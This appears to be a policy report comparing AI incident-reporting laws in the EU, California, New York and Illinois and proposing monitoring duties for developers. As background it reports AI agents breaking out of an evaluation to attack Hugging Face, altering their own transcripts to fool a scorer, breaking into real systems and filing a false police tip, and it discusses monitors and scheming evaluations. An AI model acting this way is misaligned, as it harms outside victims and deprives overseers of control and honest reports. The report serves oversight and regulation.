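The EU's AI Act has one set of duties for high-risk systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. A system is high-risk if it is used for a purpose the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

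Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to plan and run post-market monitoring, which includes collecting and analysing data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. For a hiring tool, that could mean tracking how often it rejects qualified women and qualified men. Of these laws, this one comes closest to requiring providers to measure how often a system fails in real use.

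Article 73 requires the same providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition, which covers an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
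- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report the incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within ten days if somebody has died and two if it disrupted critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Hunton, the European Commission's draft guidance gives significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of an incident or malfunction. The provider has to report such an event only if it leads to a harm on the list.

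Articles 72 and 73 were due to take effect in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, so they will have little practical effect before those dates.

Article 55 matters more for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic because it applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". These duties have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine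 for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act doesn't say how many days count as undue delay. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can choose to sign, does. Its deadlines for a first report run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| Event | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
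| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories also send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code's duties cover a model's whole lifecycle, and that the Commission accepts the Code as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A developer that declines to sign must show in some other way that it complies with Article 55.

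The Code asks signatories to monitor their models after release as well. It suggests methods such as user feedback, bug bounties and privacy-preserving analysis of logs, but it doesn't require signatories to provide a failure rate or estimate how many failures the monitoring misses.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and imposes additional duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill "very light-touch" because it relies on transparency to make developers accountable.

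The law requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights without permission, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

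A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Developers must report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. According to Brookings, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. The law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that members of the public can also report incidents, which matters when a victim notices a failure before the developer does. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation.

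SB 53 requires some reporting even when no incident has occurred. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives the interval as three months. These summaries give officials some information about models that the public can't use yet, but their usefulness depends on the quality of the developers' own assessments.

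New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of a critical safety incident. Its reporting deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours. According to a memo from the governor quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

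A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that the office can also write rules, so it may be able to clarify some of the law's vaguer terms. According to Davis Polk, the office can accept federal standards for incident reporting in place of the state's. IRMI explains that only the state can enforce the act, because private individuals have no right to sue under it.

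Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and uses the same definition. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits let people outside the company review its practices regularly, even when no incident has occurred.

### The White House and federal agencies

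On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false homicide tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that all AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, and that this process "is not optional". Federal documents now use the term "super intelligence", or SI, for all AI, whatever its abilities.

Complying with the task force's demand may be legally optional. The statement cites no statute, only a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers. Curi and colleagues point out that the task force also did not explain how it would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be. A company might still comply to stay on good terms with the government.

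The memorandum is presumably the voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), the White House said on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

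The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It also put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to the government. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision.

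NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) has the most useful definitions of the kind of failure that agents produced in 2026. A control incident is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. Such an event counts whether it happens during development, evaluation or use, even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

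For example, suppose an agent in a sealed test tries to reach the internet without being told to. If it succeeds, that is a control incident. If the firewall happens to stop it, that is probably a near miss. If the agent was following instructions that an attacker had hidden in a file, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is primarily an ordinary security problem and not a control incident.

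The recommended practices include giving agents the least access their tasks need, restricting communication between agents to intended channels, and assuming that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. Companies should also validate and secure their monitors. To do this properly, a company would have to find out how many failures its monitors miss, which no state law requires.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses the visa applications to show how a control incident differs from a cyber incident. Nobody hacked the model, and it did not hack the State Department, so a law about computer intrusions could easily miss the case.

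### The rules compared

Illinois is missing from this table because its trigger is the same as California's and New York's.

| Rule | Who is covered | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Internal use | Near misses | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 73 (binding, postponed) | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days | National authorities | Only systems on the EU market | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
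| EU Article 55 (binding) | Providers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office | Disputed | No | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Yes, for models the Act covers | No | None of its own |
| California SB 53 (binding) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Yes | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
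| New York RAISE Act (binding from 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | Yes | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House demand (legal force unclear) | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Federal officials and those affected | Yes | Not mentioned | None stated |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Companies training or evaluating capable agents | Control incident or near miss | None in law | The three agencies | Yes | Yes | None |

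The binding rules all leave out near misses, and the only rule that clearly includes them is voluntary.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is hard to classify under these definitions because it was serious but injured nobody and happened during an internal evaluation.

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, examined its four kinds of incident shortly after OpenAI confirmed its role. Three require actual harm, at least a bodily injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, so they don't apply. The fourth, deception, applies only if three conditions all hold.

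The law requires that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was possible but unclear from what was public in July. In August, METR found that the agents had worked out ways to alter their own transcripts, which made it more likely. But the agents aimed to fool an automatic scorer, and a lawyer could argue that a scorer is not part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

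The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition is arguably met, since OpenAI had not designed its test to provoke an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One could reasonably argue that the incident did meet the condition, because the statute lists both cyberattacks without human oversight and evasion of the developer's control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both on a small scale. But Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California officials said the incident did not meet the threshold.

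Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor was wrong to veto SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill. That bill would have covered autonomous model behavior that no user had requested, and critical failures of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The attack would have been easier to fit into this definition, though OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk.

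A company can be sued over an incident that it had no duty to report. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the attack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU's definition of a serious incident sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and it includes breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Protection of personal data is a fundamental right in EU law, so that part of the definition could apply if any of the five customer datasets that the agents reached contained personal data. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, explicitly lists serious cybersecurity breaches and cyberattacks, with a five-day reporting deadline and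 no requirement that anyone be hurt.

The results differ mainly because California defines an incident by how much harm it caused or how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe, while the Code defines it by the type of event. A serious break-in can therefore meet the Code's definition but fall far short of California's.

OpenAI's notification doesn't prove that the law required it, since a company may report as a precaution. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One possible gap is the Act's scope. The Act regulates models that a company has placed on the EU market, and one of the models in the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. If only unreleased models had been involved, it would be harder to show that the Act applied.

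In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their agents' break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases.

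The EU's threshold for damage is lower than California's, which is clear but very high. But the EU's definition gives no numbers, so a company can decide that an incident isn't serious enough to report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident, which the Commission calls "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Commission has published a template for reports on general-purpose models, but Tech Policy Press notes that the criteria for a serious incident are still partly unspecified.

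Under the federal definitions, the attack would clearly be a control incident, because the agents took significant actions that nobody had instructed and broke through the controls around their test. The suspicious activity that OpenAI's staff noticed on 27 June would be at least a near miss, and probably already an incident, because the agents had begun moving through the network. If a binding rule had required OpenAI to report that activity within 72 hours, the government would have known by 30 June, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Under California's 15-day deadline, the report could have arrived as late as 12 July, while the attack was under way.

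### Deadlines that start with discovery

Reporting deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system in January 2026, and Anthropic found out in August. If that had been a critical safety incident under SB 53, Anthropic could have reported it seven months after it happened and still met the 15-day deadline.

Hoefer describes a similar gap with the false homicide tip. The model submitted the tip in July, Anthropic detected it in late September, and the Philadelphia police heard about it in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months. A shorter reporting deadline would have cut the delay by only a few days, because most of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

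Suppose one developer searches its logs every week and another searches them twice a year, and both find every incident when they look. Under a rule that requires a report within 15 days of discovery, the first reports within about three weeks of an incident, while the second can take more than six months and still comply. The second also spends less on monitoring and attracts less attention from regulators in the meantime.

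New York's clock may start even later, once the developer has determined that an incident occurred. For an event like the Hugging Face attack, someone would first have to establish whether the agents deceived their developer and whether catastrophic risk had increased. Arnold and Llerena object that the state laws require this kind of information before a report is due, even though reports are supposed to produce it. A developer that investigates slowly may therefore postpone its deadline. The laws would be stronger if the clock did not depend on the developer's own conclusions, though there is reason to allow some time, since staff busy containing a break-in can't write a careful analysis of it.

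Senior Commission officials said on 31 July that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). None of the incident-reporting duties requires developers to find out how much these tools catch.

### Which obstacles do these rules address?

Of the five obstacles to verifying safety before release, the rules do the most to address long chains of action. The voluntary federal practices cover agents that cross their limits during training, evaluation or use, even when no outsider is harmed. The binding state laws cover such an agent only if somebody is injured, a catastrophic risk materializes, or the agent's deception meets all three conditions.

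For adaptive attackers, the Code of Practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, and Hoefer notes that the White House task force is also interested in jailbreaks. SB 53 has nothing comparable. If someone used a universal jailbreak to get instructions for a nerve agent but never acted on them, the developer would have no critical safety incident to report under SB 53, even though its claim that the model resists misuse would have proved false.

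Reporting laws should help with rare failures, because a regulator can collect cases that no single developer sees often. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, identifies this as the law's main purpose. It describes an "evidence dilemma", much like Collingridge's, that SB 53 is meant to ease by giving policymakers more evidence about AI's risks. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the support for them, and government bodies check the claims.

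The "verify" half is still weak. The study itself says California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and to decide how to sort the reports. In New York, a report must give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description and whether the incident was associated with internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's requirements are similar. Neither state asks how many conversations or tasks the model handled, or how the developer found the failure. Officials therefore can't calculate a failure rate from the number of reported incidents, because they won't know how much the model was used or what share of its failures was detected.

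Outsiders will know even less, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, partly to protect trade secrets and security, though the state can share them with other parts of government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year (Fisher Phillips). A researcher could learn from it, for example, that developers reported three incidents, but not whether one model caused all of them.

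Article 72 addresses differences between tests and real use by requiring providers to gather data on how a system actually performs. It will take practical effect a year from now at the earliest. It covers systems such as hiring tools, medical devices and banks' credit-scoring systems, which will need a monitoring plan. It doesn't cover general chatbots as such, so a chatbot that millions of people ask about their debts usually won't need one.

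The rules do least about harms that add up across many incidents or develop slowly. SB 53 applies its $1 billion threshold for catastrophic damage to each incident, so 2,000 separate incidents in which agents caused $1 million of damage each would not meet it, even though the total would be $2 billion. Slow harms fit the definitions even less well. The AI-written applications on Freelancer.com made honest cover letters less useful to employers, but there was no event that anyone could date. A chatbot that made each user slightly lonelier would be equally hard to report, because no user's loneliness could be confidently traced to it. The EU's definition includes indirect harm to health, but a provider would first have to connect the harm to its system. That takes a baseline and a comparison group, and none of these laws requires developers to record either.

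## What monitoring duties would follow from the limits of testing?

Most of the reporting laws apply only after a developer discovers something serious. Duties based on the limits of testing would start earlier and require evidence that could disprove the claims the developer could not verify before release. Each duty should fall on whoever holds that evidence or can collect it most easily, which is usually but not always the developer.

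### Rare failures

For failures too rare to show up in tests, a developer should regularly publish how many it has verified, how many uses of the system could have produced them, and what share of them its monitoring catches. For example, suppose a developer verifies 12 cases of a chatbot calling a lethal dose safe in 400 million conversations about health. If its monitoring catches 60% of such cases, that would suggest about 20 failures, or one in 20 million conversations.

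This duty has to fall on the developer, which may object that its usage figures are a trade secret. Rounding exposure to one significant figure would hide most of the commercially interesting detail. It would change the calculated rate by a factor of 1.5 at most, probably less than the uncertainty in the catch rate. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurers among the uses of incident reports. Both are much easier with rates than with counts alone.

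### Differences between tests and use

Before launch, a developer should file a forecast of how often the model will misbehave in each of a fixed list of ways, along with the grading instructions and a date for checking the forecast. After launch, it should apply the same instructions to real traffic and publish both sets of figures. OpenAI's deployment simulations show this is feasible for ordinary chat. A legal duty should hold the developer to the forecast it had when it decided to launch, not one it revised after release, as OpenAI's researchers revised theirs for GPT-5.4.

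It would be better to penalise developers for failing to file forecasts or check them than to fine them when their models misbehave more than forecast, because they would respond to such fines by filing high forecasts. If a forecast was too high or too low by more than a factor of five, say, the developer could not use that method to support the same claim about its next model until it had found the cause. Under this rule, OpenAI could have kept relying on its simulation to forecast lies about tools, but not calculator hacking.

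### Adaptive attackers

Attackers keep looking for jailbreaks after launch, so the developer should keep paying people to do the same. Outside testers also need access to the safeguards that customers get. The UK's AI Security Institute could not check the final safeguards of GPT-5.5, and as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out, the only assurance that they worked was OpenAI's word. A duty to give testers a working copy of the final configuration, at launch and after every major change, would let them check the safeguards themselves.

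Somebody must also have the power to restrict access when an attack succeeds. Developers could prepare narrow restrictions in advance, such as turning off hacking tasks for everyone except vetted customers, so that an order to restrict a model doesn't cut off every user, as the one on Fable 5 did. Officials can misjudge a jailbreak, so their orders should expire after a few weeks unless they renew them, and the developer should be able to appeal.

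### Long-running agents

Investigators need logs to reconstruct what an agent did. A rule to keep logs for 90 days would have allowed Anthropic to delete the evidence of Claude Opus 4.6's break-in before anyone found it, so a year is a more sensible minimum. Agents also shouldn't be able to edit the logs.

Victims of an attack by an AI agent need to know whose agent it is. If OpenAI's network had added a signed label to every outgoing request, Hugging Face could have identified the source of the attack immediately. The label could identify the company and the run without naming a customer. It would not help against agents that escape by another route, or criminals who run their own models.

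Near misses matter too, but a firewall may block thousands of harmless mistakes a day, too many for a regulator to read a report on each. Developers could report routine blocks as totals and individually describe any case where one more failure would have let an agent reach an outside system. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June would have qualified for an individual description. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examined nine safety-critical industries, considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. A reporting system for AI could use both, with voluntary reports for cases below the threshold.

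These monitoring duties should fall on whoever runs the agent. If a bank runs an open model on its own servers, the bank, not the model's developer, has the logs to preserve.

### Effects on society

No single company can measure what AI does to the job market. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, proposed in 2024 that governments link three kinds of data to find causal connections between the use of AI and its effects. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, explain what the data would cover and who has it:

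- Developers and cloud companies know which businesses have built a model into their products.
- The makers of those products know how people use them.
- Evidence of harm is scattered among companies, public bodies and the people affected.

Each kind of data has limited use alone. For cover letters, a statistics office would need to know which job sites had added a writing tool and when, how many applicants used it, and how employers' responses changed. With all three, it could compare markets that got the tool early with those that got it late. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's Office for National Statistics already receives anonymised payment data from credit card companies, so governments have handled comparable business data before.

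The public body should run these studies, because a developer has a stake in the result. Developers should supply the data, give vetted researchers access to it and help pay for the studies, perhaps through a levy based on use. They should also record a baseline before launching a feature that could plausibly affect health or relationships.

### Studies that a regulator can order

Since a law passed in 2007, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to require a manufacturer to study a drug after its approval. The study can assess a known serious risk, investigate signs of one, or look for an unexpected serious risk that the available data suggest. The FDA must first find that side-effect reports and its own surveillance of medical records would not be enough. The manufacturer has to follow a timetable, and fines start at up to $250,000 per violation and can reach $10 million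 if the violation continues.

Companies often don't finish postapproval studies on time. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues (2017) followed 614 studies dating from 2009 and 2010, some ordered by the FDA and others promised by manufacturers. Roughly five years later, only about half were complete, and about a fifth had not begun.

Delays like that would make a study of a chatbot almost useless, so an AI regulator should require ordered studies to begin before launch. In 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a drug's confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants early approval on weaker evidence. Similarly, an AI regulator could require the developer of a companion chatbot to recruit participants and measure their loneliness before launching a permanent memory feature. If the study then fell behind schedule, the developer could not extend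 the feature to teenagers. That restriction would probably motivate a large company more than a $250,000 fine.

### Safety cases that evidence can overturn

The developer should also use monitoring results to revise its safety case, the argument that its model is safe. According to Ziosi and colleagues, most risk-management standards include monitoring and review alongside the main stages of the process. A safety case that a developer writes for the launch and never reopens doesn't meet that standard. To be revisable, a safety case would state what observation would invalidate each claim and when somebody will next check it.

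Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about whether a model tries to subvert its developer's control:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

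One confirmed attempt refutes the third claim. It also casts doubt on the first two, since training and testing had not revealed the problem. If an upgrade makes a model's reasoning harder to read, the fourth claim weakens, and so does the third, because a lack of detected attempts is no longer good evidence that there were none. The developer would then have to revise its safety case even though nobody had seen the model misbehave.

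### How the published proposals compare

In September 2026 Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research organisation, published seven recommendations for incident reporting. Kara wants the mandatory rules to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make agents easier to attribute, and independent investigators would examine serious cases. A trial of legal protection would encourage early, candid reports. Developers would also have to plan fixes, and follow-up would ensure that they carry them out and that others in the industry learn from them.

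These recommendations address the gaps that the Hugging Face attack exposed, and they would probably help most with agents. But they concern events that somebody can identify, so they would not produce failure rates or reveal slow social harms.

In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to New York's RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a law can't account for agents if it selects models by the computing power used to train them. They argue that better criteria would be an agent's autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. As evidence that smaller models matter, they cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. Matias and Zhang also want common standards for analysing incidents, and rules to document and limit conflicts of interest.

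*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would treat frontier AI as a "security-critical" sector, like civilian nuclear power and aviation, and legally require an incident regime after deployment. The regime aims to counter threats to national security, so it would not cover effects on loneliness or cover letters. Industry accepts at least part of the case for sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum says in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that managing these risks requires notifying the right people promptly.

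| Gap in testing | Duty | Who bears it | Closest proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Publish failures, exposure and catch rate | Developer | Stein and colleagues, for data on use |
| Tests differ from use | File forecasts and check them | Developer | None of these |
| Adaptive attackers | Keep testing, and prepare restrictions | Developer, with a public body able to order restrictions | None of these |
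| Long chains of action | Keep logs, label agents, report near misses | Whoever runs the agent | GovAI, and Matias and Zhang for smaller models |
| Scale and time | Record baselines, run long studies, open data to researchers | Public body, with developers' data and money | Stein and colleagues |

### Objections to these duties

Monitoring could become surveillance. Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of people's chats limits political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. Under most of the duties above, the government would receive totals rather than conversations. Stein and Dunlop also mention relying on samples that people share voluntarily, or monitoring only businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries. An agent that processes invoices handles little intimate information. But checking what a monitor misses still requires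 reading some private chats, so accepting less precise failure rates for those chats is a reasonable compromise.

The cost to small developers is easier to deal with, because the duties can depend on how much a system is used. A company whose agent completes 2,000 tasks a month could not learn much about rare failures on its own. Even if it saw no failures in those tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1.5 per 1,000 tasks. The supplier of the underlying model could combine results from many of these companies. Matias and Zhang recommend shared infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, which would help small companies most.

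Nobody can monitor every copy of an open model. Matias and Zhang propose collecting reports from the whole supply chain, including cloud companies, application makers and businesses that run agents. This would cover much commercial use, but not criminals who run a model on their own computers. The safety of open models therefore has to depend more on testing before release, and any property that can only be verified by watching every user will remain unverified.

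Companies may also keep quiet for fear of lawsuits. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, so the fear is realistic. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests safe harbours, which protect companies from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as they participate in good faith. American aviation has a limited safe harbour. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

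A safe harbour for AI should be equally narrow. It could prevent a regulator or an opposing lawyer from using the report itself against the company, while leaving victims free to sue with other evidence. Without that limit, a company could escape responsibility for serious harm by reporting it.

The most serious worry is that developers will test less because they can promise to monitor later. To prevent this, a developer that relies on monitoring should have to state why it could not verify the property before deployment. The lack of a test would not count as a reason if the developer could have afforded to build one. If an existing test would have caught a failure that occurs in use, the regulator should treat it as a failure of testing, however quickly the monitor found it.

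### Who checks the monitors?

A developer that reports its own catch rate is evaluating itself. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model from outside isn't enough, because some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, and because safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Outside evaluators often can't report freely. For example, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post.

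After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced its first embedded assessments, in which outsiders work with its internal systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the plans for each organisation:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it |
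| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including cases its tests and monitors may have missed |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has preliminarily agreed to assess OpenAI's monitors again, after stress-testing them earlier. Such an assessment is the most direct check on whether the monitors work.

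Under the terms that Transluce published, its staff get six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can say publicly which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can't publish any results about internal-only models, though an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

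That last restriction is serious because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were not yet on sale. The public will learn least about such models, and outside evidence about them is the hardest to get.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

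NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

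The dispute grew in December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI treats the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo may be able to learn something about whether that part of training rewarded subversion, but it could not determine whether any model had attempted subversion during internal use, one of the four questions it set out to answer.

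Even a narrow pilot is better than none, and the law did not require OpenAI to run one. The right to disclose refusals is especially valuable because it lets assessors show readers which conclusions lack support. But an assessor can't vouch for a monitor if the company decides which records the assessor may see. Under a legal duty, assessors would draw their own random samples, plant test cases without warning the monitoring team, and speak to staff in private. They would also be free to publish their conclusions about internal models, with only genuine secrets removed.

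A developer needs some time to fix a dangerous flaw before the public hears about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published for outside assessors in September include such a period. A fixed limit, such as the software industry's 90 days, would stop a developer from delaying an embarrassing report indefinitely.

### A worked duty

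OpenAI voluntarily followed most of the steps of such a duty when it paused its long-running model and fixed the problems before restoring access. A law could make a similar sequence compulsory. The figures here are invented:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A developer lets a new model change real systems through tools, for staff or customers, and expects over 100,000 tasks in the first month |
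| Measure | The share of tasks with at least one unauthorised act, in a random sample of 10,000 tasks from the first two weeks |
| Threshold | One task in 1,000 |
| Deadline | Results within 28 days of first use, and a report within 72 hours of the first alert if an agent may have entered an outside system without permission |
| Consequence | If the rate is too high, the agent loses the permissions involved until the developer fixes the problem and a new sample passes |

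The measure counts tasks rather than acts because unauthorised acts come in clusters. Outside assessors would plant known cases to find out how many the reviewers catch. If the reviewers catch 80%, an agent exactly at the threshold would average eight detected cases in 10,000 tasks. An agent passes if the reviewers find three or fewer cases, since an agent at the threshold would have so few only 4% of the time. It fails if they find 14 or more, which would happen at the threshold only 3% of the time.

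With 4 to 13 cases, the result is unclear, so the agent keeps its current permissions but gets no new ones, and the developer reviews more tasks. The regulator would have to make the limits slightly stricter for these repeated checks, because each one gives a bad agent another chance to pass by luck.

This test distinguishes fairly well between agents that rarely overstep and those that do so more often. An agent that oversteps in one task in 10,000 would pass 99% of the time. One that oversteps in one task in 500 would fail the first check 73% of the time and almost never pass it. If each review took ten minutes, 21 people could review the sample in two working weeks, which a large developer can easily afford.

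A rate of one in 1,000 would be far too high for acts such as breaking into another company, so these fall under the separate 72-hour rule. The 72 hours start at the first alert, even if the developer hasn't decided what the alert means. If the developer misses either deadline, the agent automatically loses the permissions until the report arrives, so the developer no longer benefits from a slow investigation.
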